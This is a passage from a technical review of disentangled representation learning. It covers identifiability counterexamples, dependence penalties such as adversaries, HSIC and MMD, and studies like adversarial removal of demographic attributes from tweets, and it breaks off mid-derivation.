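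Their paper unifies 30 earlier identification results by treating a shared value as one of many possible invariances. The same theorem covers sets of samples that share only a factor's distribution. In one simulation with three factors, only the second factor's distribution changed across data sets. The learned code predicted the first and third factors well (R² of 0.86 and 0.87) but not the second (0.07). The paper also proves that factors outside the shared block are in general not identifiable. For example, the codes C and P − C fit any data that C and P fit.

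A further proposition is meant to cover the case of independence. Its two conditions are that the encoder preserves all information about the sample and that the true property is independent of the true context. The proposition is stated with "only if", but the proof is presented as showing that the conditions are also sufficient.

The two conditions are not sufficient. If P and C are independent, the codes C and P − C satisfy both, because the second condition applies to the true factors and not to the codes. A natural fix is to require the codes to be independent too. This excludes P − C, whose covariance with C is −Var(C).

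The repaired version still fails when the property has two dimensions. Let P = (P₁, P₂) consist of two independent standard Gaussians, perhaps pitch and brightness of the voice, and let C be an independent continuous variable, such as the speed of speech. Use C as the context code, and let the property code be P rotated by an angle of C radians:

Z_P = (P₁ cos C − P₂ sin C, P₁ sin C + P₂ cos C).

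- **Independence.** For any fixed value of C, this is an ordinary rotation, which leaves the distribution of two standard Gaussians unchanged. So Z_P has the same distribution for every C.
- **No information lost.** Anyone who knows C can rotate Z_P back, so the two codes determine the sample. The map from factors to codes is smooth, and so is its inverse.
- **Pairs.** Two samples that share C have two independent standard Gaussian property codes, just as the true properties would be. Pairs that share the context, with or without Szabó and colleagues' adversarial term, cannot reveal the rotation.

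But Z_P is not a function of P. The code's first coordinate is pitch when C = 0 and minus the brightness when C = π/2 ≈ 1.57. A voice with P = (1, 0) gets the code (cos C, sin C), which moves around a circle as the speaker talks faster.

The rotation also meets the assumptions of the general setting in which Yao and colleagues state the proposition. The process is smooth and invertible, the factors have a density on an open set, the encoder is smooth, the shared code contains exactly the shared factor, and both codes have the right number of dimensions.

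Preserving all information gives H(P|C, Z_P) = 0, meaning that the context and the property code together determine the property. The proof then wrongly drops C from the condition because P and C are independent, and concludes that H(P|Z_P) = 0. Independent variables can become dependent once a third is fixed. For example, if P and C are independent fair bits and Z_P = P XOR C, then H(P|C, Z_P) = 0 but H(P|Z_P) = 1 bit.

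The failure also occurs with non-Gaussian distributions. If the property has a smooth, positive density in two or more dimensions, one can use the rank construction to convert it to independent standard Gaussians, rotate these by an angle that depends on the context, and convert back. Voice codes usually have dozens or hundreds of dimensions, so they usually fall under this case.

Several additional requirements do exclude the rotation:

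- Pairs that share the property but not the context expose it immediately, because the two partners get different codes.
- The perpendicularity condition from *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* also works, if the true process satisfies it. When C changes and Z_P stays fixed, the rival decoder turns the true property as well, which moves the sample partly along the property's directions.
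- A known group of samples in which P₁ has variance 2 and P₂ has variance 1 rules it out too, since the covariance of the rotated code then changes with C.

### When independence is enough

If the property is a single number and the context varies continuously, independence identifies the property code. Suppose that the property P has a positive density on an interval and is independent of the context C, and that the possible values of C form a connected set (one without gaps). The context code already determines C. The property code is a continuous function T(p, c) that is also independent of C.

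1. For each fixed c, the codes must distinguish all values of p, so T is one-to-one in p. A continuous one-to-one function on an interval either always increases or always decreases.
2. The direction is the same for every c. Take two values p < p′. The difference T(p′, c) − T(p, c) changes continuously with c and is never zero, so it can't switch sign on a connected set.
3. Suppose T increases. Among samples with context c, the sample with property p then has the same rank by code as by property.
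4. Both the code and the property have the same distribution in every context, so a given rank always corresponds to the same code value and the same property value. T(p, c) therefore doesn't depend on c. If T decreases, the ranks are reversed in every context, and the conclusion is the same.

The code is therefore an invertible function of the property. This argument doesn't apply to the mirrored viewpoint because there are only two types of car, with nothing between them, so the code's direction can differ from one type to the other. With k separate contexts, there are 2^(k−1) ways to choose the directions (512 for ten sentences), if we treat two choices as the same when one reverses the other in every context. Only one of them is right. The property's distribution doesn't need to be symmetric either, because reversing the ranks of any continuous distribution, so that the 10th percentile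 becomes the 90th, leaves the distribution unchanged.

A continuous context doesn't help identify an angle, because a circle has no lowest or highest value. The code can add an offset to the angle that varies smoothly with the context. Even across a smooth range of car designs, each design could have its own zero direction for viewpoint, so the reference ambiguity would remain.

| Property | Context | Rival property code that survives pairs sharing the context and independent codes |
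|---|---|---|
| fair bit | bit | P XOR C |
| biased bit | bit | none |
| one number with a density | separate values | ranks reversed in some contexts |
| one number with a density | connected range | none |
| uniform angle | connected range | an offset that depends on the context |
| two or more numbers with a density | connected range | a rotation that depends on the context |

### Both kinds of pairs, tested on text

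*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* applies both kinds of pairs to text embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a text. It trains a content encoder and a style encoder to minimize reconstruction error, the squared distance between the content codes of two texts with the same content, and the squared distance between the style codes of two texts with the same style.

If the content and style losses are zero, the content code doesn't change with style and the style code doesn't change with content. If reconstruction is also perfect, the paper's theorem gives block identification of both factors. Besides the independence assumption mentioned earlier, the theorem assumes that each combination of content and style has its own embedding. It doesn't require a density, so it covers discrete factors such as the two fair bits. The context-dependent rotation doesn't meet these conditions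 because it gives the same property different codes in two contexts.

Each loss protects its own code. Without the content loss, style can leak into the content code, and without the style loss, content can leak into the style code. (The paper's appendix has these two the wrong way round.)

The paper first tested two existing style embeddings, which are meant to leave out content, on simple reviews of food or drink that were either positive or negative. A classifier could still tell from the embeddings whether a review was about food or drink, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.96. The paper then trained new style and content codes with the three losses and, in practice, a fourth that encourages every combination of codes to occur. The new style code predicted whether a review was about food or drink with an accuracy of 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. The new content code predicted sentiment,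 which counted as style here, with an accuracy of 0.53. Each code predicted its own factor perfectly.

The method did much worse on 20,000 news headlines. A language model made the pairs by rewriting each headline twice, once keeping the content and changing the style, and once keeping the style and changing the content. Reconstruction worked, but the instructions for preserving style required the same grammatical structure, so the style code mostly learned grammar. Combining the content of a headline about Australian lettuce with the style of one about investment funds gave "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand". The theorem's conditions were probably not the main problem, because the code learned what the pairs shared, which was narrower than style.

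### Recovering single coordinates

Block identification may still be too weak if the shared factor has several parts. An encoder that should learn a shape's horizontal and vertical position may learn their sum and difference instead. These are an invertible function of the two positions, so no theorem above excludes this outcome. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, showed how to design augmentations that exclude it.

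Ordinary theory assumes that an augmentation leaves the shared factor exactly as it is. Smith lets the factor fluctuate around a fixed mean. Each image i gets a recorded list of augmentation strengths, s_i, which stays the same for all its copies. In each copy, coordinate j of the factor is Gaussian with mean m_j(i) and variance

exp(b₀ⱼ + bⱼ · s_i).

The slopes bⱼ are the coordinate's variance fingerprint. They state how strongly the coordinate's fluctuations respond to each strength.

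Suppose the horizontal position has variance e^s and the vertical position has variance e^(2s), both set by a single strength s. Within the copies of one image, the two positions fluctuate independently. The covariance of their normalised sum and difference is (e^s − e^(2s))/2, which is zero only if s = 0. A learner that looks for coordinates with independent fluctuations in every image can therefore reject the sum and difference. If both variances were always equal, the covariance would be zero for every image, and the learner could not reject the sum and difference on this basis. Variance differences between known environments rule out the rotated Gaussians in the same way, but here the experimenter creates the differences.

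Smith's theorem compares models with smooth, one-to-one decoders, no added noise, and coordinates that are independent Gaussians within each image. The image means must vary in all directions, the strengths must fill an open region, and every combination of mean and strength must be possible. The style of the copies must vary in a similar way across images. If all fingerprints differ, the coordinates are determined up to order, scale and shift. Coordinates with equal fingerprints can still mix.

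In a simulation with four coordinates and a nonlinear decoder, the average correlation between learned and true coordinates was 0.778 when all images had the same strength, and 0.997 when strengths varied with a standard deviation of 0.5. The learner used only four copies per image and had to infer which strength affected which coordinate. In theory, one strength is enough for any number of coordinates with different slopes, but in a simpler linear simulation, using one strength worked substantially worse than giving each coordinate its own.

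The table shows results for images of small shapes, where the augmentations moved or resized the shape. The right-hand column shows how well the whole code predicts the three factors.

| Spread of strengths | Correlation of single coordinates with factors | R² from the whole code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.837 | 0.881 |
| 0.2 | 0.928 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| 1 | 0.579 | 0.394 |

As the theorem predicts, moderate variation improved the alignment of single coordinates while the total information about the factors hardly changed. At a spread of 1, both the alignment and the information collapsed. Larger spreads also mean larger average shifts, so the experiment can't show whether the spread or the average shift caused the collapse.

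In a second image experiment, Smith tested coordinates with equal fingerprints by assigning two coordinates to each of three colours in rendered scenes. Pairs of coordinates grouped by colour better than random mixtures of the same code in all six runs when strengths varied, and in none when they did not. The grouping was imperfect, and predicting a colour from its own pair gave an average R² of 0.50.

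The method did not require specifying which augmentation affected which coordinate, but Smith chose augmentations that each targeted one known factor. Horizontal shifts, vertical shifts and zooms are easy to apply to a small white shape on a black background. The experiments did not include natural images, for which such augmentations would be harder to build.

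## How are the encoders trained when the property is labelled?

Shared-factor pairs show that two recordings have the same voice, but not whose voice it is. Often the label is also known, as when a call centre knows who was speaking or a laboratory knows which cells it treated. Labels provide all the information that pairs do, because any two samples with the same label form a pair that shares the property. They also allow more direct training, in which a classifier's error measures how much information the property code holds about the property.

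### The objective, term by term

Most methods minimise some version of

L = E[−log h(P|Z_P)] + β·E[|X − D(Z_P, Z_C)|²] + λ·Dep(Z_P, Z_C).

The classifier h takes the property code and outputs a probability for each possible label. Dep measures the dependence between the codes, and β and λ are weights that the experimenter chooses. With the best possible h, the first term equals H(P|Z_P), so it is smallest when the property code is sufficient. The reconstruction term makes the two codes together hold everything about the sample. The dependence penalty is meant to keep the property out of the context code.

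For the two fair bits, each row of the table gives a pair of codes that minimises the objective but is not the intended split.

| Term dropped | Property code | Context code | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| label prediction | P XOR C | C | the property code alone reveals nothing about the voice |
| reconstruction | P | a constant | the word is lost |
| dependence penalty | P | the whole recording | the voice leaks into the context code |
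| none | the whole recording | a constant | the property code holds the word |
| none | P | C XOR P | the context code alone reveals nothing about the word |

The complete objective therefore still allows two wrong answers. One is a property code that absorbs the whole recording. To prevent this, one can make the code too narrow to hold the word, or drop the property encoder and give the decoder the label itself, as *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* does (Shaham, Katz and colleagues, 2021). One can also require the context code to rebuild as much of the sample as it can on its own. The other wrong answer, the code C XOR P, is harder to exclude.

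### Three ways to penalise dependence

An *adversary* is a classifier a that predicts the label from the context code. The adversary learns to predict well while the encoder learns to make it fail, which gives the penalty

Dep = max_a E[log a(P|Z_C)].

With the best possible a, this equals I(P;Z_C) − H(P). Since H(P) doesn't depend on the encoder, the penalty then measures leakage exactly, up to a constant. A real adversary is limited to a certain class of functions, so it can underestimate the leakage but never overestimate it. For example, suppose the context code consists of the two bits C and C XOR P. Together they determine the whole recording, including P, but each bit is independent of P, and a logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs, predicts P no better than guessing.

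An encoder can also raise the current adversary's error without removing the label from the code, by making the adversary confidently wrong. If the adversary is always wrong about a yes/no label, reversing its predictions gives the label every time. Even a perfect adversary tests only for the label, so it does not detect when both codes hold the word.

A *discriminator* looks for any information that the codes share. It receives true pairs, in which both codes come from one recording, and shuffled pairs, in which the context code comes from a different recording. Let T be its estimate of the probability that a pair is true, with equal numbers of both kinds. The best possible T satisfies

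log[T/(1 − T)] = log[p(z_P, z_C) / (p(z_P) p(z_C))],

and the average of this quantity over true pairs is exactly I(Z_P;Z_C). Suppose the property code is P and the context code is the whole recording. The two codes always agree about the voice in true pairs, but only half the time in shuffled pairs. A discriminator that calls every agreeing pair true is right 75% of the time, and the average log-ratio is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is the leak.

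C XOR P passes the discriminator's test because it is independent of P. An empty context code also passes, even if the property code holds everything. But when voices and words are correlated in the data, the true factors fail the test. Conditional penalties address this by holding a further variable fixed.

The remaining approach uses a formula instead of a classifier, the simplest being the squared correlation between the label and the code. For numerical labels, Shaham and colleagues strengthen it with a trained network g and penalise the largest value of Corr²(g(Z_C), P). A value of zero doesn't imply approximate independence, although they state that it does. The largest value over all functions g is the share of the variance of P that the code can predict, Var(E[P|Z_C])/Var(P). For example, let P be a speaker's pitch relative to the average, with a standard Gaussian distribution, and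 let the context code hold |P|. The code shows how unusual the pitch is but not whether it is high or low, so the best prediction of P is always zero and no function of the code correlates with it. This problem doesn't arise for a yes/no label, because its average determines its whole distribution.

*Kernel* penalties detect dependence of any shape, at least in theory. A kernel k(z, z′) scores how similar two codes are, for example exp(−|z − z′|²/2σ²). The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Shaham and colleagues list as an alternative, asks whether recordings with similar property codes also tend to have similar context codes. With k for the property code, l for the context code and primes for an independent second recording, it is

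HSIC = E[k(Z_P,Z_P′) l(Z_C,Z_C′)] + E[k]·E[l] − 2·E[m_k(Z_P) m_l(Z_C)],

where m_k(z) and m_l(z) are the average similarities of one code to all the others. With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only if the codes are independent. But its size depends on the width σ. If σ is much smaller than the typical distance between codes, nearly every similarity is close to zero, and so is the penalty, whatever the codes share.

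### The adversary that fell to chance

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's failure can be misleading. They trained an encoder to turn a tweet into a code that predicts its sentiment, and an adversary to predict the author's race from the same code. The race labels were inferred from location and dialect. The adversary is used to remove only one part of the context, race, from the property code, but the logic is the same. Both groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

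The encoder can be trained with a *gradient-reversal layer* between it and the adversary. This layer passes the code to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the error signal that flows back to the encoder by −λ. Each training step therefore updates the adversary to reduce its error and the encoder to increase that error.

The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about chance, and after 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier, which they call the attacker, on its codes. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, but it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The results on the other tasks followed the same pattern.

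| Code trained to predict | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| whether the tweet mentions a user | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| whether the tweet mentions a user | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| whether the tweet mentions a user | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only a small part of it for gender and age. The adversary's own accuracy was about 50% in every row.

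A plausible reason for the gap is that the encoder was trained only against the adversary's current state at each step, while both kept changing, whereas the attacker could be trained on a fixed code for as long as necessary. The attacker was no larger than the adversary, so extra capacity can't explain the gap. Overfitting can't either, because attackers trained on 90% of the training tweets still recovered the attributes in the other 10%, with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3%. Some of the leakage seems to come from rare words. Tweets that ten attackers labelled consistently contained rarer words than tweets on which they disagreed, and training gives the encoder few chances to adjust how it encodes rare words.

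Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat, and no setting was best for every task. On sentiment and race, training against five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%. With ten adversaries, or with one weighted at five times the default, the encoder could no longer learn the sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg also tested unbalanced data, in which one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. The attacker's accuracy was then 60.6% after training against the standard adversary, which has 300 hidden units, and 69.4% after training against one with 5,000.

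Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same thing in a network trained to predict the age of mice from gene activity. An adversary was trained to predict attributes such as the source data set from the network's internal code. During training the adversary's error rose and levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes. A logistic regression trained afterwards on the same code still recovered considerable information about those attributes. The amount recovered mostly fell as the adversary's weight grew, though not steadily.

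Paul and colleagues think the likely causes are the adversary's limited capacity and the correlation between the attributes and age. A stronger adversary could help with the first. The correlation is harder to address, because a code that predicts age well must then contain some information about the attribute. In both studies, the adversary's own score was almost useless for judging what information about the attributes remained in the code, and only the fresh classifier detected it.

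### Molecules with chosen properties

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disentangled Equivariant Representation for Explicitly Controllable 3D Molecule Generation*, follow the standard objective closely. The property is a number that matters for drug design, such as drug-likeness or how far the molecule's shape departs from a sphere (asphericity). The context is the rest of the molecule's structure. Two encoders produce the codes, a small network predicts the number from the property code, and a decoder rebuilds the molecule one fragment at a time. The training loss is

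L = |y − ŷ| + α·L_Dis + β·L_Recon,

where y is the true value of the property, ŷ the predicted one, and L_Recon adds up the errors in the fragments' types, connections and positions.

The dependence penalty L_Dis is a kernel penalty called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It joins the two codes into one list z and compares that list with a sample g of independent standard Gaussians:

MMD² = E[k(z,z′)] + E[k(g,g′)] − 2·E[k(z,g)].

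If this is zero, all coordinates are independent, so the two codes are too. This condition is stronger than the split needs, because it also makes the coordinates within each code independent of each other.

Liu and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel of width 1, which is narrow for long codes. Suppose the context code is an exact copy of the property code, the worst possible leak, and both are standard Gaussian. With one number per code, MMD² is about 0.07. With 28 numbers per code, the smaller of the two network widths they list, it is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, because almost any two codes are so far apart that the kernel value is close to zero. If the codes are that long, the penalty does little to prevent such a leak.

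Their theoretical argument for the separation also has a gap. After dropping a constant and bounding one term, they arrive at the quantity

I(Z_P;Z_C) − I(Z_P;P) − I(Z_C;X),

which training should make as small as possible. For the two fair bits, the intended split gives 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. A context code that copies the whole recording gives 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. Each leaked bit costs one bit in the first term and earns one in the last, so the leak is free unless the first term gets a larger weight. They also argue that matching the Gaussian distribution automatically maximises I(Z_C;X), but a context encoder that ignores the molecule and outputs Gaussian noise matches it perfectly and holds nothing.

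Liu and colleagues generate a molecule with a chosen property by combining the property code of one molecule with the context code of another. They compared this method with two diffusion models that take the property value as an input, HierDiff and EDM, on four properties and two data sets. Their model had the smallest error in seven of the eight cases. On the larger data set, GEOM-Drugs, its average error in asphericity was 0.246, against 0.406 and 0.455 for the other two. For drug-likeness it was 0.221, against 0.289 and 0.285. Drug-likeness runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.22 means the model controls it only loosely.

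The evidence that the context survives a change of property is mixed. Liu and colleagues used chemical fingerprints, which record the substructures a molecule contains, to measure how similar each generated molecule was to the one that supplied its context code. They compared these scores with those of training molecules that had suitable property values. On the CrossDocked2020 data set, the generated molecules scored 0.31 to 0.42, above even the most similar training molecules (0.27 to 0.28). On GEOM-Drugs, the generated molecules scored below the average training molecule for three of the four properties.

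They also report similarity between context codes, but the model's own context encoder computes those codes, so this score can't reveal leakage. The direct evidence about leakage is a set of two-dimensional plots in which the property values look sorted among the property codes and mixed among the context codes. This is weak evidence, because an attribute that a classifier recovers 56% of the time, as in the tweets, would probably look perfectly mixed in a plot.

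### Labels on both factors

Sometimes the context has a label too, such as the hospital that produced a tissue image. *Supervised contrastive learning* uses labels without a classifier, by pulling together the codes of samples with the same label and pushing apart all others. *Supervised Contrastive Block Disentanglement* (Makino, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the property code with the property label and to the context code with the label of the environment, meaning the conditions under which the sample was collected. The loss also includes a reconstruction term and a penalty that makes the property code invariant to the environment. The penalty needs no trained discriminator, so it avoids adversarial training, in which an encoder only has to fool the current discriminator.

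Makino and colleagues found that a stronger penalty improved predictions on samples from environments absent from the training data. This suggests that the property code relied less on the environment, but it doesn't show whether the context code is free of the property.

The reconstruction term trains only the decoder, so nothing trains the encoders to keep information that the two labels don't cover. If the label is the hospital, the codes can discard the thickness of the tissue slice, and the decoder then has to reconstruct the slice without it. For the two bits, labels on both factors remove every ambiguity except flipped labels, since each code has to predict its own bit. *CLEAR* (2025) calls this the doubly supervised setting and treats it as the opposite extreme from methods without labels. *Contrastive and Adversarial Disentanglement for Speaker Representations in Brazilian Portuguese*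 (Matos, Candido Junior and Ponti, 2026) combines an adversary with contrastive losses to separate speakers from recording environments.

### Two reconstructions

Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, present DISCoVeR, a method for samples from several known conditions, such as treated and untreated cells. The condition is the labelled property, and the context is whatever varies in the same way under all conditions, such as the type of cell. The property encoder receives the label together with the sample. The encoders output distributions over codes, as in a variational autoencoder. The encoders and decoders maximise the following objective, while a classifier a minimises it:

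E[log p(X|Z_C)] + E[log p(X|Z_P,Z_C)] − E[log a(P|Z_C)] − α₁·KL_C − α₂·KL_P.

One decoder rebuilds the sample from the context code alone, and another rebuilds it from both codes. The term with a is the classifier's prediction error, which the encoder is trained to increase. KL_C and KL_P measure how far the distribution of each code is from a reference Gaussian. For the property code, the reference is centred on the average context code of samples with the same label. If the context code does not depend on the property, these centres are the same for every label.

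The reconstruction from the context code alone rules out an empty context code. If it uses squared error, it can also favour C over C XOR P. Suppose the effects of voice and word on a recording add up, the two voices differ by a vector v, and the two words differ by a vector w. A decoder that receives only C outputs the average of the two voices saying that word, and its error is |v|²/4. A decoder that receives only C XOR P averages "yes" in one voice with "no" in the other, and its mean error is (|v|² + |w|²)/4. Either code leaves exactly one bit of the recording unknown, but C gives a lower error because the recordings it groups together are more similar. If voice and word interact strongly enough, C XOR P can give the lower error instead.

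The reconstruction term also works against the classifier, because the recording could be rebuilt more accurately from a context code that included the voice. So the balance between leakage and reconstruction depends on the weights of the loss terms.

Each training step updates the classifier, then the encoders and decoders. The classifier is a logistic regression that takes as input the sample rebuilt from the context code, rather than the code itself. Slavutsky and colleagues chose this input because it makes training less noisy. They acknowledge that the rebuilt sample can't hold more information about the property than the code does, and may hold less. Leakage goes unpenalised if the decoder doesn't use it or a linear classifier can't detect it.

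The objective provably has a unique saddle point, a combination of encoders and classifier from which neither side can improve, if the decoders are fixed and the allowed distributions form a convex set. But training changes the decoders, and the Gaussian distributions that DISCoVeR uses don't form a convex set, because a mixture of two Gaussians is usually not Gaussian. The result also doesn't identify the true factors, because reversing the sign of every number in both codes gives the same objective value once the decoders undo the reversal.

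The most informative test used 13,999 blood cells from eight lupus patients, with about half of the cells stimulated with the immune signal interferon beta. The test measured how well clusters of the codes matched the true groups, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). CSVAE, CCVAE and DIVA are earlier methods with two codes, and only CSVAE has an adversary.

| Method | Property code, stimulation (high is good) | Context code, cell type (high is good) | Context code, stimulation (low is good) |
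|---|---|---|---|
| CSVAE without its adversary | 0.949 | 0.702 | 0.187 |
| CSVAE | 0.939 | 0.406 | 0.002 |
| CCVAE | 0.604 | 0.683 | 0.103 |
| DIVA | 0.801 | 0.628 | 0.056 |
| DISCoVeR | 0.946 | 0.688 | 0.002 |

The adversary in CSVAE removed the stimulation from the context code, but it also removed much of the information about cell type. DISCoVeR removed the stimulation and kept the cell type information. The extra reconstruction probably explains much of this difference, since it trains the context code to stay informative, though DISCoVeR also differs from CSVAE in its reference distributions and in the classifier's input. A score of 0.002 means that the stimulation doesn't shape the clusters, but a newly trained classifier might still detect it.

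On photographs of faces with and without glasses, the context-only decoder added faint glasses to every face, the average of the two conditions. In another test, Slavutsky and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the coloured digits. With 30% mislabelled, the context-only images had an error of 0.087, compared with 0.099 for the best competitor. With correct labels, several methods did equally well.

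### What labels on the property leave open

In the two-bit example, even a perfect dependence penalty does not rule out C XOR P as an alternative context code. Pairs that share the voice leave the same ambiguity, and knowing the names of the voices adds no information about the words.

The theorem that Shaham and colleagues prove seems at first to contradict this. In their setting a sample is an invertible mixture of two independent factors, one observed and one hidden. Here the observed factor is the labelled property P and the hidden one is the context C. An encoder produces the code Z_C, and the decoder receives Z_C and the true label. The theorem covers perfect reconstruction with Z_C independent of P, and concludes that

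I(C;Z_C|P) = H(C) = H(Z_C).

The proof compares entropies:

1. The sample and the pair (C, P) determine each other, and C and P are independent, so H(X) = H(C) + H(P).
2. The sample and the pair (Z_C, P) also determine each other, and these two are independent as well, so H(X) = H(Z_C) + H(P).
3. Therefore H(Z_C) = H(C).
4. For anyone who knows P, the code determines the sample and hence C, so I(C;Z_C|P) = H(C).

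Shaham and colleagues conclude that the code recovers the hidden factor up to an entropy-preserving transformation. But the transformation can differ for each value of P, because the information in the theorem is conditional on P. With Z_C = C XOR P, the code has one bit of entropy and, given the voice, determines the word, so the theorem holds even though I(C;Z_C) = 0. Changing the voice while keeping this code turns voice A saying "yes" into voice B saying "no".

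This is the reference ambiguity again, with the roles of the factors exchanged. The number of competing codes grows rapidly with the number of sentences. If two speakers each say ten sentences equally often, the code can number the sentences in a separate order for each speaker. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to line up the two orders, and only one gives every sentence the same number in both voices.

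In a simulation, Shaham and colleagues mixed two independent uniform variables, gave the method one of them, and recovered the other up to a monotonic relabelling. This was expected, because the hidden factor was a single number and the observed one varied over a connected range. Neither is true of speech, where speaker identity takes separate values and the spoken text is not a single number. Code and condition also looked independent in a statistical test (p-values of 0.75 and 0.83), but the rivals would pass such a test too.

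Labels can also be coarser than the property. If the label records only whether the speaker is a man or a woman, an ideal penalty removes only that distinction from the context code. The rest of the voice, such as the accent, can end up in either code. When the decoder receives the label instead of a property code, as in Shaham and colleagues' method, the context code has to hold the rest of the voice along with the words.

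## What independence should be required when property and context are correlated?

Several of the penalties above push the two codes to be independent of each other, which works against the correct separation when property and context are correlated. Real factors are often correlated. For example, pet dogs appear in living rooms more often than working dogs do.

### What full independence costs

Change the example of two fair bits so that P and C agree in 90% of the recordings. Voice A now usually says "yes" and voice B usually says "no". Someone who knows the word is still uncertain about the voice by

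H(P|C) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits,

so the two factors share I(P;C) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Suppose the context code holds all of C and the two codes are independent. The context code determines C, so the property code must be independent of C too. Then

I(Z_P;P) ≤ I(Z_P;(P,C)) = I(Z_P;C) + I(Z_P;P|C) = 0 + I(Z_P;P|C) ≤ H(P|C) = 0.469.

The property code therefore loses at least 0.531 of its one bit, the amount of information the factors share. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general form of this bound for removing a concept A from data X. A code independent of A holds at most H(X|A) bits about X, and each further bit reveals at least one bit about A.

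The loss can also fall on the context code. For any two codes,

H(P|Z_P) + H(C|Z_C) + I(Z_P;Z_C) ≥ I(P;C).

The information each code lacks about its own factor, plus the information the codes share, must be at least I(P;C): H(P|Z_P) + H(C|Z_C) + I(Z_P;Z_C) ≥ I(P;C). This follows from I(P;C) ≤ I((P,Z_P);(C,Z_C)) by expanding the right side with the chain rule. If I(P;C) is 0.531 bits and the codes share nothing, together they must lose at least 0.531 bits about their own factors.

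Even 0.469 bits is out of reach. Rassouli and Gündüz (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy*, derived the most that a code can hold about one variable while staying independent of another, for cases where the variable to hide is binary. Here their formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) · 1 = 0.2 bits.

A code that reaches this value has three symbols, "A", "B" and "?". If the word is "yes", recordings of voice B get the symbol "B", and recordings of voice A get "A" one time in nine, at random, and "?" otherwise. If the word is "no", the voices swap roles. For either word, 10% of the recordings get "A", 10% get "B" and 80% get "?", so the symbol gives no information about the word and identifies the voice in only one recording in five.

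A decoder can still rebuild every recording from this symbol and the word, because "?" means that the voice is the usual one for that word. Reconstruction and independence are both perfect, yet the symbol is a poor code for the voice. It also breaks the invariance condition I(Z_P;C|P) = 0. Voice A gets the symbol "A" whenever it says "no" but rarely when it says "yes", so the symbol carries 0.469 − 0.2 = 0.269 bits about the word even when the voice is known.

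A deterministic encoder does worse. The only non-constant codes it can produce that are independent of the word are P XOR C and its negation. P XOR C records whether the voice is the unusual one for the word. This happens 10% of the time for either voice, so the code alone gives no information about P.

A code that depends on the voice alone also ends up empty. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves this for any two dependent bits. In the example, if u is a value of such a code, then

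P(C=1|u) = 0.1 + 0.8 · P(P=1|u).

Independence requires the left side to be 1/2, which happens only if P(P=1|u) is also 1/2. The table shows how many bits about the voice a code can hold while it is independent of the word.

| P and C agree in | Bits shared | Upper bound H(P given C) | Best code | Best code that depends only on the voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.6 | 0 |
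| 90% | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If independence must be exact, the last column falls to zero as soon as there is any correlation. A penalty with a finite weight does little harm when the correlation is weak. At 51% agreement, the correct codes share only 0.0003 bits, so they incur almost no penalty. The damage becomes serious at moderate and strong correlations.

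### A linear example

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that independent codes cannot both be sufficient when the factors are dependent. This also follows from the inequality above. They then compared three training objectives on a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

P and C are Gaussian with variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8 in training and 0 in the test. Each sample has two noisy measurements, x₁ = P + n₁ and x₂ = C + n₂, and both factors have labels in training. Each code is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and is rescaled to predict its factor. The score is the share of variance explained, 1 minus the mean squared error. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its printed results fit 0.1, which the calculations below use. With 0.01, training on labels alone would explain almost as much of the variance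 in the test (98.9%) as in training (99.0%).

**Labels only.** The sum P + C is large compared with the noise, and the difference P − C is small. The best predictor shrinks the sum by 1.8/1.9 = 0.947 and the difference by 0.2/0.3 = 0.667. For P, this works out as

0.807x₁ + 0.140x₂,

where 0.807 is the average of the two factors and 0.140 is half their difference. The weight on x₂ is useful in training, because C is a second, rough measurement of P. The error is 0.081, so the predictor explains 91.9%. Without the correlation, the error is

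(0.807 − 1)² + 0.140² + 0.1 · (0.807² + 0.140²) = 0.124,

and the predictor explains 87.6%. If the correlation reversed to −0.8, it would explain 83.3%.

Gaussian codes are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated. The best pair of uncorrelated codes predicts P as 1.066x₁ − 0.460x₂. This subtracts part of the context measurement, and with it much real information about P. The prediction explains 69.8% of the variance in P in training and 65.0% in the test.

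**Conditionally independent codes.** Now require the codes to be independent once P is fixed, and also once C is fixed. Write z_P = ax₁ + bx₂ and z_C = cx₁ + dx₂. Given P, x₁ varies only through its noise, with variance 0.1, while x₂ has variance 1 − 0.8² + 0.1 = 0.46. Given C, the two variances are exchanged. The two conditions are

0.1ac + 0.46bd = 0 and 0.46ac + 0.1bd = 0,

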